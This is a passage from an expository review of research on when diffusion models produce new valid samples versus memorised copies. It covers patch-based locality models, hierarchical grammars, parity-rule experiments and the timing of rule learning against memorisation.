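To test the boundary, Hunt and colleagues calculated the weights for 5 × 5 patches, using between 256 and 16,384 images from CIFAR-10 and a collection of faces. The uncertainty about which training image a patch came from fell with the noise roughly as predicted, although for photographs they could calculate only an upper bound on the mutual information. They also denoised one training image and one unseen image at σ = 1. Patches 5 pixels wide gave poor results on both, while patches 15 pixels wide restored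 the training image perfectly but the unseen one badly. The best width for the unseen image was 7 pixels, just below the boundary.

If each pixel's denoiser receives only part of the image, the number of training images N needed to avoid memorisation is exponential in the information that denoiser receives, not in the number of pixels. For photographs, whose statistics look similar at different scales, Hunt and colleagues estimate that ln N has to grow only as the image width to the power ε, with ε typically 0.1 to 0.3. With ε = 0.1, if 10,000 images were enough at a width of 32 pixels, about 450,000 would be enough at 1,024 pixels.

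### Comparisons with trained networks

The local model gives a single output for each starting noise, so researchers can compare it with a trained network image by image. The usual measure is r², the share of the variation between pixels that the local model's prediction accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect match and can be negative for a bad one.

Kamb and Ganguli compared their theory with convolutional networks without attention, trained on handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and faces. The best-matching version of the theory had a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96. They set the patch width at each noise level by measuring the trained networks, so the theory isn't entirely independent of what it predicts, but a single width per noise level leaves little room to fit individual images.

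Hunt and colleagues removed this dependence by choosing the patches that worked best on about 2,000 held-out images. They also tested diffusion transformers and U-Nets with attention, which have no obvious reason to be local because every part of the image can influence every other part. Each network was trained on 10,000 images. The median r² was as follows.

| Images | Transformer, 30 epochs | Transformer, 400 epochs | U-Net, 30 epochs | U-Net, 400 epochs |
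|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Digits | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Clothing | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Agreement peaked at about 10 to 30 epochs and then slowly declined. At the peak, a U-Net, a transformer and the local model gave nearly the same picture from the same noise, even when built from separate sets of images.

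Hunt and colleagues say that the small decline in r² in the table understates the visible change. By 300 epochs, the transformers' outputs had changed from mosaics into coherent pictures. Transformers trained on separate data still produced similar pictures, so they had gone beyond local patches without starting to copy their training data.

Kamb and Ganguli's networks generated trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the local model often made the same mistake from the same noise. Late in sampling, the local model's patches are less than about five pixels wide, so parts of the image turn into legs regardless of how many legs there already are. Pham's one-sleeved shirt, which looked like a sign of an overloaded memory, could equally be a mosaic of shirts with and without sleeves. The local model has the advantage of predicting which starting noise leads to which mistake.

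### Locality from the data

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that the locality comes from the training images. Small filters might explain why a convolutional network is local, but not why transformers behave the same way.

The argument starts from the best possible linear denoiser, the *Wiener filter*. It splits an image into the principal components of the data, which are the patterns along which images vary most, and keeps a fraction λ²/(λ² + σ²) of each, where λ² is the component's variance and σ is the noise's standard deviation. For example, suppose an image has two neighbouring pixels, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. At σ = 1, the filter estimates the first pixel by weighting its own noisy value by 0.37 and its neighbour's by 0.28. At σ = 0.1, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. A neighbour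 is useful when a pixel's own value is unreliable, and more so if the two are strongly correlated. In varied photographs, nearby pixels are the most correlated, so the filter uses a patch around each pixel that shrinks as the noise falls.

Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly a network's output at one pixel responds to each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer showed similar patterns, and both resembled the filter. On centred photographs of faces, the patterns weren't local. They depended on the output pixel's position and followed correlations between distant features, such as the two eyes.

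In their most direct test, they added the letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, in a random colour and sometimes very faintly, and trained a new U-Net. The new network's responses took on the shape of the W. Its architecture was the same as before, so the change must have come from the data. They conclude that the architecture's main role is to capture the locality already present in the images.

They also compared several formulas with a trained U-Net on CIFAR-10. Kamb and Ganguli's model had an average r² of 0.30, below the Wiener filter's 0.41. A related patch method from *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* reached 0.52, and Kamb and Ganguli's model reached 0.59 when its patches were derived from the filter. A second U-Net, trained from a different random start, reached 0.85, so even the best formula missed much of what the two networks had in common. These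 figures are far lower than those Kamb and Ganguli reported, but the two studies used different networks, and one reports means while the other reports medians.

The filter's good performance suggests that novelty could also come from a bias towards linearity. A purely linear denoiser generates samples from a Gaussian, which are new but aren't mosaics of pieces of the training samples. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their models can't express this bias, so they can't separate the two explanations.

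### What a partial view reveals about a rule

None of these image collections has a known rule, so a high r² doesn't show whether the mosaics are valid. We can check validity with bit strings that must have even parity. Suppose the training strings are (+,+,+), (−,−,+) and (−,+,−), and the denoiser computes the first two bits from the first two coordinates and the third bit from the last two. By Kamb and Ganguli's theorem, it can generate exactly the strings whose first pair and last pair both occur in the training set at those positions. These are the three training strings plus (+,+,−) and (−,+,+). Both new strings have odd parity, so they are invalid. The denoiser can't generate the one remaining valid string, (+,−,−), because neither of its pairs occurs at the same position in the training set.

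Adding (+,−,−) to the training set makes the model's output worse. Every pair then occurs in both positions, so the model generates all eight strings equally often, and half of them are invalid.

The same happens in groups of any size. If a group of G bits is drawn uniformly from the even-parity strings, any G − 1 of them behave exactly like independent coin flips. For each of the 2^(G−1) patterns these bits can form, exactly one value of the remaining bit makes the number of −1s even, so each pattern belongs to exactly one valid string. All valid strings are equally likely, so all the patterns are too.

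A patch that leaves out at least one bit of every group therefore has the same distribution as a patch of random bits, with or without noise. With unlimited data, the best estimate of bit j from such a patch is tanh(xⱼ/σ²), which depends only on xⱼ. When data is limited, any other pattern in these patches is a coincidence of the training set and not part of the rule.

Suppose each row of a 6 × 6 image is a group of six. A 5 × 5 patch never contains a whole row, so a local model trained on unlimited data would get each row right half the time and all six rows right once in 64. Nearly all its outputs would be new, and 98% would be invalid. Running the sampler for many steps can sometimes spread information from patch to patch, but it wouldn't help here because each bit's estimate doesn't depend on its neighbours.

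The larger patches used at high noise can contain a whole row, but they don't make up for this because the rule has little effect on the estimate at that noise level. The rule affects the estimate of a bit only through the product of tanh(x/σ²) over the other five bits. For a string whose noisy coordinates are all ±1, that product has a magnitude of 0.0009 at σ = 2, compared with 0.245 for the bit's own value. At σ = 0.5 it is 0.997, enough to determine the bit, but by then the patches are too small to contain the row. Shrinking the patches as the noise falls suits photographs, whose broad outlines remain visible through heavy noise, but parity needs large patches at low noise.

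The shape of the patch matters as well as how much information it carries. A patch of one row carries at most 5 bits, far below the threshold of 12 for 4,096 strings, so a model restricted to rows could learn the rule without memorising. A square patch large enough to contain every row in full would be the whole image, which carries 30 bits at low noise, and the model would memorise. The statistics that Lukoianov and colleagues describe wouldn't lead a network to use rows as patches, because any two bits in a group of three or more are uncorrelated. When estimating one bit, the Wiener filter therefore gives all the other bits zero weight at every noise level.

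Counting rules are easier to learn from part of a sample. If exactly 3 of 36 bits are +1, then each bit is +1 with probability 1/12, which a denoiser can learn from single bits. A model that generated every bit independently with that probability would satisfy the rule 23% of the time, compared with about once in ten million for random bits. Larger patches provide more information, since no patch ever contains more than three +1s. If exactly 18 of the bits are +1, single bits carry no information about the rule, but pairs carry a little because two bits agree slightly less than half the time (17/35).

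Wang and colleagues found a matching difference when transformers could use all 36 bits. These models learned counting rules about as quickly as parity in groups of two. Their autoregressive models show the effect of partial views directly, because the context grows one bit at a time. When these autoregressive models learned parity, the loss on valid strings differed from the loss on random strings only at the last bit of each group, where the context contains the other G − 1 bits.

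### Attention and longer training

Local views can thus produce new, locally consistent images without any global rule. Defenders of diffusion models can reply that modern networks don't stay local. Kamb and Ganguli compared their model with a CIFAR-10 U-Net that has attention layers, which connect distant parts of the image. The median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the exact fit. In many cases the network seemed to turn the mosaic into a coherent object by sharpening the foreground and smoothing the background. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Finn and others in which a final attention layer made distant regions consistent with each other. Hunt and colleagues observed coherent pictures after 300 epochs, which suggests that longer training has a similar effect.

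A model that simply used larger patches at low noise would cross the boundary and copy its training images. The networks in those experiments became more coherent without copying, so they may be using a summary of the distant pixels instead of all their values. For example, the number of legs already present takes far less information to represent than the pixels of those legs. For parity, the summary needs only one bit, the product of the other G − 1 bits in the group. Hunt and colleagues' theory allows for such summaries but doesn't explain how training would find them. Attention alone doesn't guarantee that training will find them, since Wang and colleagues' transformers had access to every bit from the first training step and still failed to learn parity in large groups.

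## The view that the complexity of the rule sets how much data is needed

Some rules may be harder to learn than others even when a network can use the whole sample. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) argue in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* that each rule has its own *sample complexity*, the number of training samples a network needs to learn it. With fewer samples, longer training leads only to copying. The sample complexity doesn't depend on how many samples are available, and it shouldn't depend much on the network, as long as the network is deep enough.

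They worked this out for artificial grammars in which some rules relate neighbouring letters and others relate distant ones. A model can therefore learn some of the rules without the others, and a program can check which ones it has learned.

### A grammar with hidden levels

The grammars come from the *Random Hierarchy Model*, which some of the same researchers introduced in 2024. To produce a string, one replaces a single hidden symbol with s symbols from the level below, then replaces each of those in the same way. After L rounds, the string has s^L visible letters. Every level has its own vocabulary of v symbols, and every hidden symbol has m equally likely expansions, called synonyms. The experimenters pick the expansions at random once and then keep them fixed. No two symbols share an expansion, so each string can be traced back to only one starting symbol.

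Here is a small grammar of this kind, with L = 2, s = 2, v = 3 and m = 2:

| Level | Symbol | Expansions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | X | PQ or RR |
| 2 | Y | QP or PR |
| 2 | Z | QQ or RP |
| 1 | P | ab or cc |
| 1 | Q | ba or ac |
| 1 | R | bb or ca |

Suppose we start from X and choose PQ. If P then becomes cc and Q becomes ba, the string is ccba.

The string aaba is invalid because no symbol expands to aa. In abcc, both pairs are valid, but both come from P, and no symbol expands to PP, so the string is invalid. A model that had learned only the level-1 rules would avoid the first error but still make the second.

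The grammar has three starting symbols, and each string takes three expansions with two options each, so 3 × 2³ = 24 of the 81 possible strings are valid. In general, the number of valid strings is v·m^((d−1)/(s−1)), where d = s^L is the string length and the exponent is the number of expansions.

*Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026) measures how strict a grammar is by the fraction f = m/v^(s−1) of possible groups of s symbols that it uses. In the example, f is 2/3 at both levels. At f = 1 every string is valid, so there is nothing to learn.

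### Finding synonyms from their context

A learner sees only the strings, not the hidden symbols P, Q and R, but these symbols affect which letters tend to occur together. In the small grammar, the third letter depends on the first two as follows.

| First two letters | Third letter is a | Third letter is b | Third letter is c |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab or cc | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| ba or ac | 50% | 25% | 25% |
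| bb or ca | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The pairs ab and cc share no letters, but the same letters follow them with the same frequencies, because both come from P and everything outside the pair depends only on P. A learner that groups pairs by what surrounds them therefore recovers the three hidden symbols. If it has seen abba but never ccba, it can replace ab with its synonym cc to produce a new, valid string. Favero and colleagues compare this to word2vec, a 2013 method that gives similar representations to words that occur in similar contexts.

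Learning these groups helps a denoiser, which has to estimate each corrupted letter from the others. In a string of eight letters with s = 2, the best guess for the first letter depends on the other seven only through three quantities: the second letter, the hidden symbol above letters 3 and 4, and the hidden symbol above letters 5 to 8. Once a network represents the level-1 symbols, it can use the contexts of pairs of them to find the level-2 symbols, as it did with pairs of letters.

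### Why higher levels need more data

The correlation between a letter and a pair is the probability that they occur together minus the product of their separate probabilities. For a random grammar with large v and m, its typical size is

√(1/(v³m^(ℓ+2))),

where ℓ is the level of the lowest symbol from which both descend. The pair consists of visible letters when ℓ = 2 and of hidden symbols at level ℓ − 2 when ℓ is higher. Each further level weakens the correlation by a factor of √m, because one more random choice among m expansions comes between the two.

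A finite training set gives only an estimate of this correlation. A particular letter and a particular valid pair occur together in about one string in v²m, so with N strings the sampling error is about √(1/(v²mN)). The correlation becomes detectable when it is as large as the error. Setting the two equal gives

N ≈ v·m^(ℓ+1).

Unlike the higher levels, the lowest level has valid groups with no internal structure, so a network only has to see them. By the same analysis, this takes about v·m samples, though later work by the group uses v·m^(ℓ+1) for this level too. All these figures leave out constant factors, so they indicate a scale and not an exact cut-off. In the small grammar, the formula gives 24 for the top level, which is the total number of strings in the language, but v and m are much too small there for the estimate to be meaningful.

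Learning a whole grammar requires v·m^(L+1) samples, which grows much more slowly than the number of possible strings. With v = 16, m = 4 and s = 2, increasing the string length from eight letters to sixteen raises the number of samples needed from 4,096 to 16,384, while the number of valid strings rises from 262,144 to about 17 billion. A network could therefore learn the grammar without a dataset that is exponentially large in the length of the strings.

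The derivation assumes that a network learns a level when the relevant correlations become detectable. To test this, Favero and colleagues trained U-Nets on two-level grammars and found that the training set size at which half the outputs satisfied the top-level rules grew roughly as m³, as predicted. They also found that the amount of data needed by a simple clustering program, which grouped pairs by their measured correlations, grew at the same rate.

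They also replaced parts of a string with synonyms and measured how much the network's internal activations changed. The network began to satisfy the rules at one level just as its activations stopped depending on which synonyms appeared at the level below. This is fairly direct evidence that the network groups synonyms, but it doesn't establish that it finds them through correlations. For a one-layer model, they proved that the first step of gradient descent sets the weights to the measured correlations, plus a constant. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that deep convolutional networks can learn these grammars level by level, but the networks are trained on strings labelled with their starting symbol, and a generative model doesn't receive those labels.

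### When strings become valid and when they become copies

In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on finite sets of strings until the models memorised them. The main grammar had v = 16, m = 4, L = 3 and s = 2, so the predicted number of samples needed was 16 × 4⁴ = 4,096, out of 262,144 possible strings. At each check they generated 1,024 strings and counted how many were valid and how many were copies of training strings.

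With N = 256, the model first produced new strings that broke the rules, then valid strings that were mostly copies of its training data. It never produced many that were both new and valid. The same was true for every N below 4,096. With N = 16,384, the strings became valid after roughly 4,000 training steps, and copying began much later, though even a perfect learner would repeat a training string one time in 16 at this size. The model with N = 4,096 also got its error rate below 15% before it started copying.

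For the largest training set, they checked the choice of expansions as well as validity. A model stopped at 32,768 steps used all the expansions about equally often and chose them almost independently of each other, as in the grammar.

The network had about 400 million parameters in every run. At the 3.6 bits per parameter measured in language models, that is enough to store all 262,144 strings about 300 times, so a shortage of capacity can't explain the difference between these runs.

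Missing rules probably don't explain why the network failed to learn the grammar from small training sets. Each string uses one of 64 top-level expansions, so it takes about 300 strings, on average, for all of them to appear. A set of 1,024 strings almost certainly includes all 64, yet the network trained on that many learned to produce valid strings only by copying its samples. A cleverer learner might work out the grammar from fewer than 4,096 strings, which is the number needed to find the rules through correlations.

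### Partial generalisation

With a deeper grammar, a training set can be large enough for a model to learn some levels but not others. In one such grammar, with v = 16, m = 3, L = 5 and s = 2, each string has 32 letters and there are about 10¹⁶ valid strings.

| Level | Letters that one rule spans | Samples needed | Are 1,024 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 144 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 432 | Yes |
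| 3 | 8 | 1,296 | Slightly too few |
| 4 | 16 | 3,888 | No |
| 5 | 32 | 11,664 | No |

Favero and colleagues trained a network with 700 million parameters on 1,024 of these strings. Errors at levels 1 and 2 fell early in training, level 1 before level 2. The network never learned the rules at levels 4 and 5. Errors at those levels stayed high until it began to copy its training set, and then fell because the copied strings were valid.

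Before the model starts copying its training samples, it is in a state called *partial generalisation*, where it generates new strings that are correct over short distances but hardly ever valid as a whole. A model that had learned levels 1 and 2 perfectly but chose the level-2 symbols at random would satisfy the remaining rules about once in 120,000 tries.

Comparing two models trained on separate data would not have revealed the problem. When Favero and colleagues trained a second network on another 1,024 strings, its predictions stayed close to the first network's until memorisation began. Both had learned the same lower levels and lacked the same upper ones. The same may be true of the two face generators that agreed before they started to copy their training data.

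This explanation of mosaics differs from the one based on patches. The U-Nets in these experiments could combine information from the whole string, but they produced strings that were only locally correct because the correlations between distant letters were too weak to detect in 1,024 samples. If that is also why image generators draw trousers with three legs, more training images should reduce such errors without any change to the network, whereas they would help much less if the cause is the network's reliance on small patches.

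### The phase diagram

The results divide a diagram of training time against number of training samples into three regions: partial generalisation, full generalisation and memorisation.

The time to learn a level is proportional to the number of samples that level requires, and adding more samples doesn't change it. Copying starts at a time proportional to the number of training samples, N, because each sample has less weight in the loss as N grows. With fewer than v·m^(L+1) samples, a model goes straight from partial generalisation to memorisation. With more, it generalises fully before it memorises, and this phase lasts longer as N grows.

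If both proportionalities hold, then

τ_mem/τ_rule = c·N/(v·m^(L+1)),

where c depends on the network and the optimiser. The innovation window opens when this ratio exceeds 1. So the complexity of the rule and the amount of data matter through their ratio, and how fast a particular network memorises only shifts the point at which the window opens. In the three-level experiments that point was close to the predicted 4,096 samples, but nothing in the theory fixes c, and another set-up could well need several times as many.

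### Which samples a model memorises first

The diagram represents memorisation as happening to the whole training set at once. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether some strings are memorised before others. There were two reasons to expect that unusual strings would be memorised first. Once a model has learned what most samples share, the unusual samples account for most of the remaining loss. The theory of associative memory also suggests that an isolated sample should form a more distinct energy minimum than one close to many others.

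In the standard grammars, all valid strings are equally likely. To make some rarer than others, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues made the expansions at one level unequally likely, choosing the k-th with probability proportional to k^(−α). They trained on 20,000 distinct 16-letter strings from a language of 6.4 billion. At each check, they generated 100,000 strings and recorded which training strings had appeared for the first time.

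Strings made of common parts appeared first, and the average time of first appearance fell steadily as a string's log-probability rose. Repetition can't explain this, because no string occurred twice in the training set. Chance can explain only a little of it, because with α = 1 a perfect learner would produce even the most probable string in at most about 0.3% of batches of 100,000.

The likely reason is that a common part occurs in many different training strings, so it has a larger total weight in the loss, as a duplicated image does. Removing duplicates before training therefore doesn't protect all the remaining samples equally.

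Copying of parts also came before copying of wholes. To measure it, one has to allow for parts that match by chance. If a share p of the generated parts occur in the training set, and a perfect learner would have a share q, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues compute

λ = (p − q)/(1 − q).

If the rules were equally likely, there would be 98,304 possible half-strings, and 20,000 training strings would contain about a third of them. If half of a model's half-strings matched the training set, λ would be about 0.25. In the experiments, λ rose before any whole copies appeared, and it rose first for half-strings that used the most common expansions.

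At about the same time, the models began to produce common expansions more often than the grammar does, and rare ones less often. The share of valid strings also fell temporarily. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the network was reusing capacity that had supported the rules, which is consistent with the dip being smaller in larger networks. They call the overuse of common features "slop", after the popular word for bland AI output. The held-out loss usually started to rise before this phase, so early stopping can avoid it, but the gap was short enough that training slightly too long would reach it.

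They found the same order in photographs when they trained a model on 10,000 CelebA faces. They estimated how typical each face was from 40 labelled attributes, such as baldness. The model copied faces with common combinations of attributes earlier than others, and the faces it generated became more typical just before it began copying.

In the grammars, the one exception was that models no longer memorised common strings first when the starting symbol was the one with unequal expansions. Several studies of language models have also found that rare texts are over-represented among memorised texts. Those studies looked mostly at models that predict the next token, and nobody has yet repeated the grammar experiment with such a model.

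### How far the grammars resemble language and images

A hierarchy of hidden symbols is a reasonable first model of text and images, because sentences are made of phrases and words, and pictures are made of objects and their parts. But English sentences don't all have the same tree, and some constructions are far more common than others. Researchers have relaxed the assumptions of a fixed tree and equally common constructions one at a time, mostly for tasks other than generating whole samples.

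Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, gave the expansions at one level unequal probabilities. An expansion with probability p then needs a number of samples proportional to 1/p, so there are many thresholds instead of one. For networks that had to predict the starting symbol of a string, the error fell as a power of the number of training samples instead of dropping sharply. If the k-th expansion has a probability proportional to 1/k², for example, halving the error takes four times as much data. A model of natural data would then learn common constructions from much less data than rare ones, and it would not learn the whole rule at any single dataset size.

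They also studied transformers that predict the last letter of a string. These also learned the grammar in stages, and unequal expansions didn't change the overall rate at which the loss fell with more data. The predicted number of samples needed to learn level ℓ rises faster in this case, as v·m^(2ℓ−1). For the three-level grammar above, that is 16,384 samples instead of 4,096.

The fixed tree is a more serious simplification, because it gives the learner the boundaries of each group of letters. The diffusion experiments went further by using U-Nets with filters as wide as the groups. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) lets symbols expand into either two or three others. Strings then vary in length, and the same letters can come from different hidden symbols. If ab and abc are both valid groups, a learner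 given abc has to determine whether the c belongs with the first two letters or with what follows.

The amount of data needed to name the starting symbol still grew as a power of the vocabulary size v and the number of rules. With three levels and a quarter of all pairs and triples in use, the theory predicted growth with the fifth power of v, and convolutional networks closely matched this prediction. On a set of grammars with fewer rules, transformers also followed the predicted growth but needed far more samples than a network designed around groups of two and three. The network's design thus seems to change the constant factor but not the rate of growth. Parley and colleagues tested only classification, and every branch of their trees still had the same depth, whereas real sentences can nest one clause inside another. Cagnetta and colleagues add that natural data may contain context effects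 that no tree can describe.

Some evidence comes from natural data. Favero and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model on about 10 billion tokens of web text. After 100 million tokens, its output was a jumble of unrelated words. After a billion, short phrases made sense but sentences did not, and by the end its sentences were mostly coherent. The distance over which its words were correlated also grew during training. They also used the successive layers of an image classifier to compare real images with those generated by a model trained on ImageNet. The generated images first became indistinguishable from real ones in the early layers, which respond to local features such as textures, and then in progressively deeper layers.

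Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), also uses the grammars to predict what happens when one adds noise to a sample and then removes it with a diffusion model. High-level features should change abruptly once the noise passes a certain level. Such a transition appeared in experiments on images and text.

These results show that natural data has structure at several scales and that models learn the small scales first. They don't test the formula, because nobody knows what v, m and L would be for English. The text model also made a single pass through its data, so the number of samples and the length of training increased together, and we can't tell which of them was needed for coherence over a longer range. Favero and colleagues expect learning to be smoother on natural data than on the grammars, where it happens in distinct steps.

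The account also depends on the rule leaving correlations between parts of a sample, as random expansions nearly always do. According to Parley and colleagues, earlier work showed that learning becomes practically impossible for long strings when the expansions are chosen to cancel those correlations. Parity over a large group of bits is a rule of this kind. It is very short to write down, but any incomplete subset of the bits looks random.

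## Does the model learn the rule before it memorises? Experiments with parity

Stopping early gives valid new samples only if the model learns the rule before it memorises its training set. Wang and colleagues measured when each happens, using data where the group size G controls how hard the rule is. At G = 2, each bit must match one other bit, while at G = 36, each bit depends on all the others in the image.

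As G grows, a model has to combine more bits at once, but the rule doesn't get longer. In these experiments, "complexity" means the number of bits to be combined. *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* (2026) uses parity as its example of a rule that takes one line to state but that no sum of functions of fewer bits can reproduce.

### The set-up

Each image has 36 bits in a 6 × 6 grid, and G is 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 or 36. Wang and colleagues trained diffusion transformers on fixed sets of between 1,024 and 65,536 different valid images. The transformers treat every bit as a separate token, so attention can connect any two bits from the first layer onwards. The networks ranged from three layers and 2.2 million parameters to twelve layers and 130 million parameters. Most runs used six layers and 16.5 million parameters.

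Wang and colleagues trained each diffusion model for a million steps with the Adam optimiser, in batches of 256. With 4,096 training images, a run used each image 62,500 times. At intervals during training, they generated 2,048 images from the same starting noises so they could track how each one changed.

As before, τ_rule is the step at which more than 90% of the images are reliably valid, and τ_mem is the step at which more than 10% are copies. For the scaling fits below, they added the chance rate to the 10% threshold. In their tests of training settings, they also discarded any τ_rule that came after τ_mem, since a model can pass the 90% threshold by copying alone.

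### One run from start to end

With G = 3 and 4,096 training images, the six-layer network's outputs aren't bit strings at first, because many of the 36 numbers are far from both +1 and −1. They become bit strings between roughly step 30 and step 300. For thousands of steps afterwards, the network generates effectively random bits, and about one image in 4,096 is valid by chance.

Between training steps 10,000 and 30,000, the share of valid images jumps from chance to nearly 100%. Images from almost all starting noises become valid at about the same time, which suggests the network has changed in one general way instead of correcting images one by one. At step 119,000, nearly all images are valid and hardly any copy a training image.

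Substantial copying begins at around 492,000 steps and is much less orderly. At successive checks, the same starting noise may give a copy, then a new image, then a copy again. Copies are more likely to stay copies than to revert, so their number slowly rises, but many images are still new when the run ends. A few images also become invalid again. The innovation window lasts for nearly half of the run's million steps.

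### What moves each time

The next table gives both times for each group size. The τ_mem values come from the power laws that Wang and colleagues fitted for each G, evaluated at 4,096 training images.

| Group size G | τ_rule (steps) | τ_mem at N = 4,096 (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 | 370,000 |
| 3 | About 10,000 | 520,000 |
| 4 | About 100,000 | 620,000 |
| 6 | Around 100,000, in the runs that learned it | 560,000 |
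| 9 | Not within a million | 440,000 |
| 12 | Not within a million | 480,000 |
| 18 | Not within a million | 440,000 |
| 36 | Not within a million | 490,000 |

τ_rule rises a hundredfold from G = 2 to G = 4, while τ_mem varies by less than a factor of two over the whole table and has no clear trend. A network that has learned nothing about groups of 18 starts copying training samples at about the same step as one that learned the rule for groups of three long before. So memorising doesn't seem to depend on having learned the rule.

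The number of training images N has the opposite effects. With G = 2 or 3, the accuracy curves for 1,024 and 65,536 images are indistinguishable, and with G = 4 or 6 the larger sets make τ_rule slightly later. But τ_mem follows

τ_mem ≈ 35·N^1.14

across all group sizes, so doubling the training set multiplies it by about 2.2. Bonnaire and Favero, with their colleagues, had found growth in proportion to N on images, and their calculations also predicted that the time to learn the shared structure wouldn't depend on N. They had to judge that time from FID and losses, whereas here a program checks the rule itself. For small G, at least, the prediction holds.

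The fitted formula is an extrapolation for training sets as large as N = 16,384 or 65,536. *When rule learning breaks*, an earlier version of the study presented in 2025, reports that at these sizes copies stayed at the chance rate for all one million steps.

Theory also suggests that τ_rule should rise steeply with G. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that fully connected networks need at least on the order of d^(k−1) gradient steps to learn the product of k bits out of d, for k ≥ 2. To estimate one bit, a denoiser needs the product of the other G − 1 bits in its group, so going from G = 3 to G = 4 should multiply the time by about 36. The observed factor was about 10. The conjecture concerns a different kind of network that gets fresh samples at every step, so only the direction of the effect is comparable.

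Part of the difficulty is finding the group. For G = 3, there are 595 pairs of other bits that might determine a given bit. For G = 6 there are 324,632 sets of five, and for G = 9 about 24 million sets of eight. Any incomplete part of a group looks random, so a nearly correct set can't be told apart from a wrong one. But the search can't be the whole difficulty, because the networks also failed to learn the rule at G = 36, where there is only one group and so no need to search.

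### When the window closes

The length of the innovation window is the fitted τ_mem minus τ_rule. The fitted τ_mem is 208,000 steps at N = 2,048 and 459,000 steps at N = 4,096.

| Group size G | Window at N = 2,048 | Window at N = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 210,000 steps | 460,000 steps |
| 3 | 200,000 steps | 450,000 steps |
| 4 | 110,000 steps | 360,000 steps |

Doubling the data roughly doubles the window for the easy rules. It more than triples the window for groups of four, because the model's slow start on them shortens the window by a fixed number of steps, regardless of the amount of data.

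With groups of six, memorising the training images can take about as many steps as learning the rule. Wang and colleagues found that the six-layer network memorised sets of 1,024 or 2,048 images before it could learn the rule, but could learn it from 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384. According to the fit, copying starts at 95,000 steps with 1,024 images, about when successful runs learn the rule. With 2,048 images it starts at 208,000 steps, which should leave a little time to learn the rule first. But the estimate of 100,000 steps for learning the rule comes only from runs that succeeded, so it leaves out slower runs. The network also starts to move towards the training images well before copies make up 10% of its output. With 8,192 images, τ_mem is about a million steps, so the network has the entire run to find the rule.

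This explanation works for small training sets but is incomplete for large ones. When Wang and colleagues repeated the G = 6 experiment, two of three runs learned the rule from 4,096 images, but only one of three did from 65,536. Copying can't have stopped the two failed runs with 65,536 images, since according to the fit it wouldn't have begun for another ten million steps. The 2025 version already noted that more data "can help or hinder" at this group size. Whether a network learns a rule this difficult within a million steps seems to depend considerably on chance, including its random starting weights, and three runs at each size are too few to tell how the odds change with N.

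It is also unclear why groups of nine or more fail. Wang and colleagues suggest that τ_rule keeps rising with G until it passes τ_mem. But tenfold growth per bit would put groups of six at ten million steps, and some runs learned them in about 100,000. The failure to learn groups of nine must also have another cause when a network wouldn't begin to copy its training set within a million steps. Either the network needs a longer run to learn the rule, or it never learns it with this kind of training. Runs of ten million steps with 65,536 images would help show which.

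Every training set contains more than enough information to recover the rule. Writing + as 0 and − as 1 turns each parity condition into a linear equation, and a program that looks for such equations could recover all of them by Gaussian elimination. About 45 random valid images would be enough for any group size, with at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. Unlike the grammars of Favero and colleagues, where more samples revealed weak correlations, parity leaves no such correlations within a group. Extra samples therefore help mainly by giving the network more time before it memorises.

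### Larger networks

Wang and colleagues compared networks of 2.2, 16.5 and 130 million parameters at N = 4,096. The larger ones learned the rule sooner but also began copying training samples sooner, so a larger network doesn't necessarily have a longer window between the two. The smallest barely memorised anything within a million steps.

In that last result, the small network was probably slow, like the narrower face generators of Bonnaire and colleagues, rather than short of capacity. At the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter from language models, it had room for all 4,096 images more than 50 times over.

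Increasing a network's size by adding layers did extend the range of rules it could learn, and speed may not explain this effect. *When rule learning breaks* compared networks of three, six and twelve layers, all of the same width. The twelve-layer network learned groups of six and ended with more than half its images both new and valid, while the shallower ones did much worse. However, even the 130-million-parameter network failed from G = 9 upwards.

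Changing the training settings didn't widen the range either. For G = 6, the usual learning rate of 0.0001 gave both the earliest rule learning and the earliest memorisation. Higher and lower rates could delay copying, but rates of 0.001 and above prevented the network from learning the rule. A large learning rate can therefore keep a model from memorising without making its new samples valid, which was the worry about Wu and colleagues' theorem. Weight decay had little effect on either time until it was strong enough to interfere with rule learning. It greatly reduced copying in Gu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, so this benefit may not carry over from photographs to bit strings.

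### How the basins of attraction change

To see what changes inside the denoiser, Wang and colleagues mapped its output around individual images. They chose a training image a and a valid image b outside the training set that differed from a in two bits of one group. Flipping just the first of those bits in a gives an invalid image c, and flipping just the second gives another, d. The four images are the corners of a square, with a and b at opposite corners. The *basin* of an image is the set of noisy points that the denoiser moves towards that image.

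In the run with G = 3, the four basins were the same size at step 14,000. The denoiser had learned that every coordinate should be +1 or −1, but not which combinations were allowed. By step 119,000, the basins of a and b had expanded into those of c and d, but were still equal in size, even though the network had trained on only one of a and b. By step 492,000, a's basin had taken over part of b's, so some noisy points closer to b now led to a.

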